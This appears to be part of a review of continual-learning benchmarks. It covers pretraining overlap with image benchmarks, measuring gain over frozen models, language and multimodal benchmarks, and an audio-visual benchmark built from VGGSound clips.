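Zhou, Cai and colleagues proposed four datasets that they considered far from ImageNet: ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, OmniBenchmark (300 classes from many fields) and a sequence from VTAB, a collection of varied recognition datasets. If these datasets are far enough from ImageNet, a frozen pretrained model should score well below joint training on them. The scores that Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues report for the frozen ViT-B/16 can be used to check this.

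| Dataset | Frozen model (%) | Joint training (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 2.6 |
| VTAB | 92.4 | 95.5 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.8 | 93.8 | 7.0 |
| OmniBenchmark | 75.3 | 83.8 | 8.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 67.1 | 86.9 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9 | 86.6 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 42.2 | 70.8 | 28.6 |

VTAB leaves less room for improvement than CIFAR-100, so unfamiliar-looking data do not guarantee an informative test. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A leave the most, but neither contains classes that are new to a model pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains images that ImageNet models tend to misclassify and has only about 30 training images per class, so a low score may reflect hard images or too few examples. In the 2024 comparison, DER with a pretrained transformer scored within four points of the best method on ImageNet-R but 24 points below it on ImageNet-A.

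ObjectNet's licence prohibits training models on it, so Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues replaced it with Stanford Cars, although current papers still use ObjectNet. Fine-grained datasets such as Stanford Cars seem better for testing new classes, provided that a frozen model does badly on them.

#### Removing overlapping classes

A designer can remove every class that the model was pretrained on. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) looks for these classes by matching words in the class names of the benchmark and the pretraining dataset, then using CLIP to compare the names' meanings and flagging pairs with a similarity above 0.83. In Meta-Album, a collection of image datasets, this method found similarities with ImageNet-1K even among satellite images and human actions.

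This remedy addresses the overlap in classes directly, but it would probably delete most of CIFAR-100 if the model had trained on ImageNet-21K. It also requires a list of what the model was trained on. CLIP was trained on captioned images and has no class list, and Korte and colleagues point out that the pretraining data of released foundation models are usually unpublished. The alternative is to pretrain a model on chosen classes and stream different ones, as Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues did with ImageNet. This separates the classes cleanly, but the starting model is weaker.

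#### Data newer than the pretraining

Photographs taken after a model finished pretraining cannot have been in its training data, but they may show classes it has already seen, such as bicycles. Newer data are therefore most useful when they cover facts or products that did not exist during pretraining. Later models may have been trained on the same photographs. For example, a model pretrained on recent web images may have seen the CLEAR photographs.

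#### Reporting the gain over the frozen model

The last remedy keeps the benchmark but subtracts the frozen model's score from the method's. This takes almost no extra work and is possible even if nobody knows what the pretraining data contained. But the result depends on the classifier used on top of the frozen features. APER beats SimpleCIL by 3.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.8 on ImageNet-R, but trails the RanDumb classifier, on the same kind of frozen features, by 1.7 and 0.6 points. On ImageNet-A, SimpleCIL is the stronger frozen baseline, scoring 49.44% to RanDumb's 42.2%. A fair report would subtract the better frozen score on each dataset.

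Subtraction also doesn't separate new knowledge from better use of old knowledge. If training on ImageNet-R raises accuracy, the model may have learned what cartoons of goldfish look like or only adjusted features it already had. This hardly matters when choosing between methods, where the gain is the most useful of the four remedies. Studying how a network learns unfamiliar classes still requires controlled pretraining or random weights.

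Swapping one pretrained model for another is a much weaker check for leakage. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* replaces CLIP with DINOv2 and takes the high scores as proof that its gains do not come from leakage. But DINOv2 was also pretrained on a huge dataset, so the swap changes the overlap with the benchmark without removing it.

### Language and multimodal models

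A language model can produce any text from the start, so its set of possible answers never grows. A sequence of language tasks therefore has the form of domain-incremental learning, even when the subject matter is entirely new. The stages may not be labelled tasks. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in continued pretraining the model adapts to a stream of text.

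Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-CL*, built a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. It has two settings:

- **Domain-incremental.** The model learns remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance in turn. The test questions come from the same datasets as the training questions.
- **Ability-incremental.** The model learns to read text in images, solve mathematical problems, count objects and operate screen interfaces. The test questions come from different datasets, so the model has to apply each skill to unfamiliar material.

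Zhao, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7b, a model with seven billion weights, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. After training on all five domains, its accuracy on driving was 0.79%, compared with 15.59% before any of the training. Sequential training had made the model worse than it was at the start, which a comparison with zero or chance would not have shown. Using a separate set of matrices for each domain, with a learned component to choose among them, gave 51.89%. They also criticise an earlier benchmark because the model had already trained on some of its datasets, the same overlap as in image benchmarks.

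*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether a system improves with experience. The benchmark has no growing label set. It defines a task as a series of related problems with a hidden structure that no model could have learned in pretraining. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It should need fewer queries as it learns the conventions, until a migration halfway through changes some of them.

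Each system runs twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The score is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

$$\text{Normalised gain} = \frac{\text{reward with experience} - \text{reward without}}{\text{maximum reward} - \text{reward without}}$$

A system that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, achieves 25% of the possible improvement. This is another form of the gain over the frozen model, with the system without experience as the frozen baseline.

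The highest average gain over six subject areas was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. Special memory tools did no better. With GPT-5.4, one tool tied with the plain history (20.2% to 20.1%), and two others gained 7.8% and 8.6%. Gain should be read alongside reward, because a system that starts poorly can improve a lot and still finish low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained 18.2%, but its reward was well below that of several systems with smaller gains. Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that keep their experience outside the weights, so the results do not show whether updating the weights would work better.

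*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) arranges professional assignments in ladders of five levels, where later levels build on earlier work. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels. That figure reflects both what the system learned from earlier levels and what it could already do, which the fresh-start comparison separates.

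## Accessibility and comparability: a benchmark built from audio-visual clips

Even an informative and realistic benchmark is of little use to researchers who lack the resources to run it or cannot relate its scores to results they know. Designers therefore also aim for accessibility and comparability.

Accessibility means that another group can repeat the test. The dataset has to be small enough to download and store, and training has to run on hardware a university laboratory might own. Licences must let others use the data and the code. The data also have to stay available, because a group that starts two years later should train on the same examples.

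Comparability matters most when a benchmark adds a modality, such as sound, to the images that most continual-learning research uses. If replay scores 23% on Split CIFAR-100 and 28% on a new benchmark of video clips with sound, the higher score may come from the sound, fewer classes, more training data or an easier scenario. A comparable benchmark copies the scenario, the number of classes and the number of examples from an established image benchmark, so there are fewer explanations for a difference in scores besides the added modality.

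### Three sequences from one set of clips

In *Beyond Unimodal Learning*, Sarfraz, Zonooz and Arani (2024) built a benchmark from VGGSound, a collection of about 200,000 ten-second YouTube clips in 309 classes. They state four principles: the benchmark should meet Farquhar and Gal's conditions for an informative test, correspond to single-modality benchmarks, pose real-world difficulties, and be accessible to the wider research community.

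The benchmark has 100 classes, in five supercategories of 20 subclasses each, with a target of 500 training clips per class. That gives about 50,000 training clips, roughly the number of training images in CIFAR-100. The test set has 50 clips per class, half as many as in CIFAR-100. The benchmark has one sequence for each scenario except task-incremental learning.

| Sequence | Scenario | Tasks | Contents of each task | Chance level |
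|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-VGGSound | Class-incremental | 10 | Ten new classes, in a random order | 1% |
| Dom-VGGSound | Domain-incremental | 10 | Two new subclasses of each supercategory | 20% |
| GCIL-VGGSound | Generalised class-incremental | 20 | 1,000 clips from at most 50 classes | 1% |

In Dom-VGGSound, the model predicts only the supercategory. The examples of "animals" are owls hooting and crickets chirping in the first task, then gibbons howling and woodpeckers pecking trees in the second. GCIL-VGGSound follows Mi and colleagues in choosing the classes and the number of samples at random, with a fixed seed (1992) so that everyone gets the same stream.

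The paper's lists of supercategories are inconsistent. The main text gives home, sports, music, people and vehicles, while the appendix has animals in place of home. The owls and gibbons suggest that the appendix is right, so anyone rebuilding Dom-VGGSound from the main text alone would probably use a wrong label.

The model receives four frames from each clip, along with the sound as a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. The spectrogram covers 257 frequencies and 1,004 time steps. One ResNet-18, a standard image network, processes the frames and another processes the spectrogram. A further layer combines their features before classification.

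### What the pictures add to the sound

Sarfraz and colleagues compared training on sound alone, on frames alone and on both. The replay results below are averages over three runs with 1,000 stored clips.

| Sequence and input | Plain sequential (%) | Replay (%) | Joint (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq, audio | 7.60 | 18.06 | 53.47 | 23% |
| Seq, video | 6.37 | 11.23 | 34.52 | 17% |
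| Seq, both | 8.24 | 28.09 | 58.21 | 40% |
| Dom, audio | 26.89 | 35.31 | 57.48 | 28% |
| Dom, video | 24.80 | 27.73 | 42.87 | 16% |
| Dom, both | 27.38 | 36.00 | 61.66 | 25% |
| GCIL uniform, audio | 20.34 | 27.32 | 44.02 | 29% |
| GCIL uniform, video | 11.47 | 15.53 | 26.23 | 28% |
| GCIL uniform, both | 24.73 | 34.27 | 49.32 | 39% |
| GCIL long-tailed, audio | 19.00 | 27.25 | 43.23 | 34% |
| GCIL long-tailed, video | 10.43 | 14.24 | 25.19 | 26% |
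| GCIL long-tailed, both | 22.03 | 31.60 | 47.17 | 38% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's scores and does not appear in the paper. For example, the value for Seq-VGGSound with both inputs is (28.09 − 8.24) / (58.21 − 8.24) = 40%.

With both inputs, replay has its highest accuracy on Dom-VGGSound and its lowest on Seq-VGGSound, yet it closes only a quarter of the gap on Dom-VGGSound, compared with two fifths on Seq-VGGSound. The five-way choice in Dom-VGGSound explains most of the difference in accuracy. A model that got 90% right on the last Dom-VGGSound task and guessed on the other nine would score 27%, almost exactly what plain sequential training scored. On Seq-VGGSound it would score about 9%.

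Adding video frames to audio raised replay's accuracy on Seq-VGGSound by 10 points. It also raised joint training's accuracy by 4.7 points, so perhaps half of replay's gain comes from frames making clips easier to recognise under any kind of training. The rest is evidence that a second modality helps a model learn in stages. On the uniform GCIL-VGGSound stream, replay gained 7.0 points and joint training 5.3, so much less of replay's gain can be credited to reduced forgetting. On Dom-VGGSound, joint training gained 4.2 points, but replay gained only 0.7, which is within the variation between runs.

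Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that using multiple modalities considerably reduces forgetting. Their detailed analysis mainly used Seq-VGGSound, where the evidence is strongest. Replay's average accuracy on a task just after training on it was 75.5% with sound alone and 77.9% with sound and vision, a small difference. At the end of the sequence, its accuracy on the nine earlier tasks was 11.4% with sound alone and 18.6% with both. (The paper gives the buffer size for these figures as 1,000 clips in one place and 2,000 in another, but they fit the final scores for 1,000 better.) The model with both inputs also had a weaker recency bias.

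Their explanation is that the two signals change in different ways. A change from day to night alters the pictures more than the sound, and a change from indoors to outdoors may do the opposite, so one signal can stay reliable while the other shifts. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because the tasks in Seq-VGGSound are random groups of classes with no controlled change in lighting or place.

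#### A method that aligns the two signals

The paper's own method, SAMM, builds on replay. It adds separate classifiers for sound and pictures alongside the fused one, and keeps the outputs of all three close to their earlier values on stored clips. It also trains the audio and visual encoders so that clips far apart in one set of features are far apart in the other. At test time, it sums the three classifiers' scores, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

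With 1,000 stored clips, SAMM reached 34.51% on Seq-VGGSound, 39.49% on Dom-VGGSound and 38.04% on the uniform GCIL-VGGSound stream. Its Seq-VGGSound result was 6.4 points higher than that of plain replay. Nearly half of this improvement came from the weighted sum at test time, which does not affect how the model learns or forgets. With only the pictures as input, SAMM did slightly worse than plain replay, at 10.08% compared with 11.23%.

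### Other things that change with the modality

Comparing sound alone with sound and pictures on the same clips controls for the classes, their order and the number of examples, but not for everything.

#### A larger model

The two-input model has two encoders and therefore about twice as many weights as a single-input model. To check whether size explains the gain, Sarfraz and colleagues halved the number of channels in both encoders, which they say makes the model roughly the same size as a single-input one. Halving the channels of a convolutional network cuts most of its layers to about a quarter of their weights, so the reduced model may have had fewer weights than the single-input model.

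SAMM's accuracy fell from 34.51% to 32.93%. This control was not run for plain replay, which gives the clean comparison between one and two inputs. But size alone could explain plain replay's 10-point gain only if plain replay lost about six times as much accuracy as SAMM did.

#### A larger buffer

Sarfraz and colleagues limit the buffer by number of clips, but a clip with frames takes more memory than one without. If the four frames take as much space as the spectrogram, a fair comparison is between 1,000 clips with both signals and 2,000 with sound only. Replay with both signals is still ahead on Seq-VGGSound, by 28.09% to 23.41%, and on the uniform GCIL-VGGSound stream, by 34.27% to 31.30%. It falls behind on Dom-VGGSound, by 36.00% to 38.23%, so a designer with a fixed amount of memory would do better there to store more clips with sound only.

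Accuracy also depends on how the audio is processed. When Sarfraz and colleagues raised the audio sampling rate from 10,000 to 20,000 samples per second, SAMM's accuracy on sound alone rose from 24.61% to 29.07%. Two groups using the same clips at different sampling rates could therefore get results that differ by more than those of many published methods.

#### Pretrained encoders

A similar benchmark produced different results on forgetting. In *Audio-Visual Class-Incremental Learning*, Pian, Mo and colleagues (2023) also split 100 VGGSound classes into ten tasks of ten, with about 50,000 training clips. They built two smaller sequences from other collections, with 28 and 30 classes. They froze two encoders pretrained without labels and trained only the layers that combine the signals and classify the clip. Replay methods could store 1,500 clips.

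The table gives average incremental accuracy for four methods. SS-IL is a replay method that prevents training on new classes from lowering the scores of old ones.

| Average incremental accuracy (%) | Audio | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 24.40 | 23.06 | 26.21 |
| LwF | 49.49 | 49.10 | 59.34 |
| SS-IL | 57.88 | 53.86 | 69.20 |
| Joint | 66.22 | 61.75 | 78.63 |

Using both signals instead of sound alone raised accuracy by 11 points for SS-IL and 12 points for joint training. SS-IL closed about the same share of the gap with sound (80%), video (80%) and both (82%), while LwF closed 60%, 67% and 63%. Here the second modality made the classes easier to recognise but had little effect on how much the methods lost by learning in stages. Perhaps a second signal does less to prevent forgetting when the encoders are frozen, since their features cannot drift.

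Video also trailed sound by less with pretrained encoders. In joint training, the gap was 19 points in the benchmark of Sarfraz and colleagues and 4.5 points in that of Pian and colleagues. The two studies used different classes and measures, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the poor video scores on Seq-VGGSound are probably due as much to the network as to the video itself.

The 26.21% for plain sequential training is not directly comparable with the 8.24% on Seq-VGGSound, because the first is an average incremental accuracy and the second is a final accuracy. A model that recognised 89% of the latest task's clips and none of the earlier ones would average 26% over ten tasks.

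#### When a second signal hurts

*Recent Advances of Multimodal Continual Learning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of everyday activities recorded by ten people wearing smart glasses. When the model trained on all the activities at once, it did better with video and acceleration data than with video alone. When it learned the activities in sequence, video alone did better, even with methods designed to limit forgetting. An added input that helps in joint training may therefore not help in sequential training, so a benchmark has to measure both.

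### What the labels leave out

The comparison between sound and pictures assumes that each clip's label describes both. An automatic pipeline produced VGGSound's labels by checking the sound and the central frame of each clip. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) re-examined all 15,446 test clips with paid annotators and their own experts, found three kinds of problem, and published the corrected test set as VGGSounder.

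VGGSound gives each clip only one label, although most clips contain more than one class. A clip might show a drum kit and an acoustic guitar, and a model that names the guitar is marked wrong if the label is drums. The models that Zverev and colleagues tested scored substantially lower with the original labels than when any class present in the clip counted as correct.

Some VGGSound classes overlap or mean the same thing, such as "timpani" and "tympani", or "dog barking" and "dog bow-wow". If a benchmark's 100 classes included both members of such a pair, its best possible score would be lower.

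The sound and the pictures do not match in 48.43% of the test clips. More than a quarter of the labels in VGGSounder are audible but not visible, while very few are visible but not audible. A model given only frames therefore has a disadvantage that no learning method can remove, which probably explains part of the gap between audio and video on Seq-VGGSound. Sarfraz and colleagues mention clips labelled as clapping whose frames show the performers on stage.

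Another problem with Dom-VGGSound is that some clips could fit more than one label. Cricket chirping is one of the two classes that introduce "animals" in the first task, but Zverev and colleagues list it among the sounds that often occur in the background with no visible source. Given a clip of people talking while crickets chirp, a model could reasonably answer either "animals" or "people".

Joint training uses the same faulty labels, so they affect the share of the gap closed less than they affect raw accuracy. The labels matter more for conclusions about what each signal contributes. Four models trained on VGGSound classified between 4% and 11% of the test clips correctly from sound alone but incorrectly when also given the pictures. A second signal may therefore worsen predictions on some Seq-VGGSound clips even when it helps overall.

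Scoring existing models against the VGGSounder labels may be a partial remedy. VGGSound's test set has about 50 clips per class, which matches the number that Sarfraz and colleagues use. If these are the same clips, researchers could rescore the models without retraining them. The training labels would not change, and Zverev and colleagues think those labels most likely have the same faults.

### As large as CIFAR-100, but harder

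Seq-VGGSound has the same number of classes, about the same number of training examples and the same scenario as Split CIFAR-100 with ten equal tasks, but it differs in difficulty. In the 2026 comparison by Liu, Li and colleagues, joint training reached 71.15% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.21% on the VGGSound clips with both pictures and sound and 34.52% with pictures alone. Plain replay with 500 stored examples scored 23.41% on CIFAR-100 and 21.44% on Seq-VGGSound. This two-point difference does not show whether sound helps or hurts, because the pictures, labels and networks also differ.

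The evidence about modality comes from comparing audio or video alone with both together on the same clips, not from matching CIFAR-100. The match lets researchers reuse buffer sizes and task counts, and check whether methods that did well on images also do well on clips.

The other two sequences match image benchmarks less closely. The domain-incremental sequence built from CIFAR-100's superclasses has 20 labels and five tasks, while Dom-VGGSound has five labels and ten tasks. To build an image counterpart to Dom-VGGSound, a researcher would have to group the superclasses into broader ones, and the choice of grouping would affect the difficulty.

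GCIL-VGGSound resembles the version of CIFAR-100 that Kanagarajah and colleagues used, but halves the maximum number of classes per task to 50. If the number of classes is drawn evenly from 1 to 50, a class has a 23% chance of being absent from five tasks in a row, compared with 3% in the CIFAR-100 version. These longer absences should make forgetting worse.

Scores on the two sequences are also not directly comparable. GCIL-VGGSound contains 20,000 clips, two fifths of the number in Seq-VGGSound, which probably explains why joint training scores 49.32% on its uniform version and 58.21% on Seq-VGGSound. A buffer of 1,000 clips is 5% of the shorter stream and 2% of the longer one. Because a single seed fixes the draw of classes, the spread over three runs shows how much the starting weights matter but not how much a different draw would.

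### How accessible the clips are

The benchmark was meant to have 500 training clips per class, but some VGGSound classes are too small and some of the YouTube videos are no longer available. Most classes have 500 clips, but those in the sports supercategory have fewer, so the benchmark is slightly unbalanced.

Missing videos are a lasting problem for any dataset that consists of links. A group that rebuilds the benchmark later will find fewer clips, and its scores will differ from published ones for reasons unrelated to its method. Fixed seeds do not help, because shuffling a shorter list with the same seed gives a different order. Sarfraz and colleagues promised to release the dataset files for this reason. NeurAI-Lab's *MultiModal-CL*, the official code repository, has a licence, but a code licence does not determine who may copy other people's videos.

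The benchmark also needs more computing resources than CIFAR-100, despite having the same number of examples. A CIFAR-100 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while a single spectrogram has 258,028, or 84 times as many, and each example also includes four video frames. The training clips total about 139 hours of video.

Crediting a gain to a modality also multiplies the number of runs, because each set-up must be repeated for each kind of input. Plain sequential training, joint training and replay with three buffer sizes make five set-ups. Running them on three kinds of input and four streams, with three seeds each, took 180 training runs before any new method was added. Sarfraz and colleagues did not tune their settings extensively, and say that doing so could improve their results.

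*Beyond Classification* (Dobrzeniecka, Szatkowski et al., 2026) uses accessibility as one of five criteria for comparing benchmarks for continual retrieval, where a model has to find the right caption for an image or vice versa. Of five earlier benchmarks, three pass on accessibility. One fails because it needs a prohibitive amount of computing, and the other because it relies on private data and has no public code. These two are also the only ones that test models on unfamiliar kinds of data, another of the criteria. Five benchmarks are too few to prove a trade-off, but broad testing does tend to need more data and computing.

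Dobrzeniecka and colleagues give their own benchmark full marks, so the scoring is not independent. They do support it by reporting that one run through the seven tasks takes five to six hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Other benchmark papers could report running times too. Repeated runs would be practical at that speed, but they report no error bars.

### Multimodal benchmarks without an image counterpart

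In their survey, Yu and colleagues distinguish three ways to build a multimodal benchmark. Designers can collect new data, link several existing datasets, or split one dataset, as Sarfraz and colleagues did. Splitting is the quickest, but it tends to produce balanced classes and little of the complexity of real data. P9D, one of the collected datasets, has more than a million image-text pairs of real products, in nine tasks that follow industrial categories. Of the eight benchmarks in the survey's table, only the VGGSound one includes sound, and only it includes the standard domain-incremental scenario.

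#### Linking unlike tasks

*CLiMB* (Srinivasan, Chang and colleagues, 2022) links four existing tests of vision and language. The model first answers questions about images. It then decides whether a caption fits a pair of images, whether an image supports a statement, and which of four answers about a scene is right. The benchmark is task-incremental because the model has a separate output layer for each task, with between two and 3,129 possible answers. Sarfraz and colleagues object that *CLiMB* does not meet Farquhar and Gal's conditions and has no counterpart among the established image scenarios.

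Audio-visual clips suit a controlled comparison better than tasks that match captions to images, because either signal in a clip can often identify the class by itself. Removing one signal from a caption-matching task would not give a useful comparison, since nobody can tell whether a caption fits an image without seeing the image.

The benchmark's designers had a different question in mind, namely whether a model that keeps learning tasks with images and text becomes better at later tasks, including some with images only or text only. They measure transfer to the next task relative to a model trained on that task directly:

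$$\text{Transfer} = \frac{\text{score after earlier tasks} - \text{score when trained directly}}{\text{score when trained directly} - \text{chance}}$$

On the four-answer task, where chance is 25%, direct training scored 61.31% and sequential training 59.47%, a transfer of about −5%. None of the methods achieved notable positive transfer, and most made learning new tasks harder. Subtracting the chance level lets the designers compare tasks with very different numbers of answers, although the tasks still differ in other ways.

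#### Changing the modality between tasks

In some newer benchmarks, the modality changes from task to task. *Continual Learning for Multiple Modalities* (Jin and Kim, 2025) uses photographs of objects, videos of human actions, depth images of rooms and recordings of environmental sounds, each from its own dataset. It starts from CLIP and uses CLIP's image encoder for all four modalities. L2P finished with 68.66% on images, 70.71% on video, 24.75% on depth and 17.00% on audio.

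These differences cannot be attributed to modality, because the classes and datasets also differ and CLIP's encoder had already been trained on ordinary images. The design does test whether training on one kind of signal damages what the model learned from another, which paired clips do not test.

*Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the three scenarios by mixing classification and retrieval in a single stream of 16 tasks. The encoders stay frozen, and only a small layer on top of them learns. Besides accuracy, the evaluation covers whether general concepts keep their position relative to specific ones in the model's feature space, which a benchmark scored only by class labels would not measure.

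#### An argument against copying image benchmarks

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues object to comparability as a goal for retrieval benchmarks. In classification, a small shift in an image's features doesn't change the predicted class unless the image crosses a class boundary, but in retrieval the same shift can change which caption ranks first. A benchmark copied from class-incremental learning would therefore miss the failures that matter most for a search engine. The researchers built their sequence from seven kinds of image, including photographs, paintings, cartoons and medical scans, and ordered them from easiest to hardest for the pretrained model.

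Their results partly support the objection. Several methods designed for other forms of continual learning did no better than plain sequential training, which ranked the right image first for 36.2% of captions. Their own method, which trains separate small modules for each kind of image and chooses among them, reached 47.5%.

But when a sequence has no established counterpart, readers have little to check its scores against. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reversed the order of the seven tasks, their method's lead over the next best shrank from 9.1 points to 2.2. An older retrieval method, DKR, rose from seventh of the eight trained methods to second.
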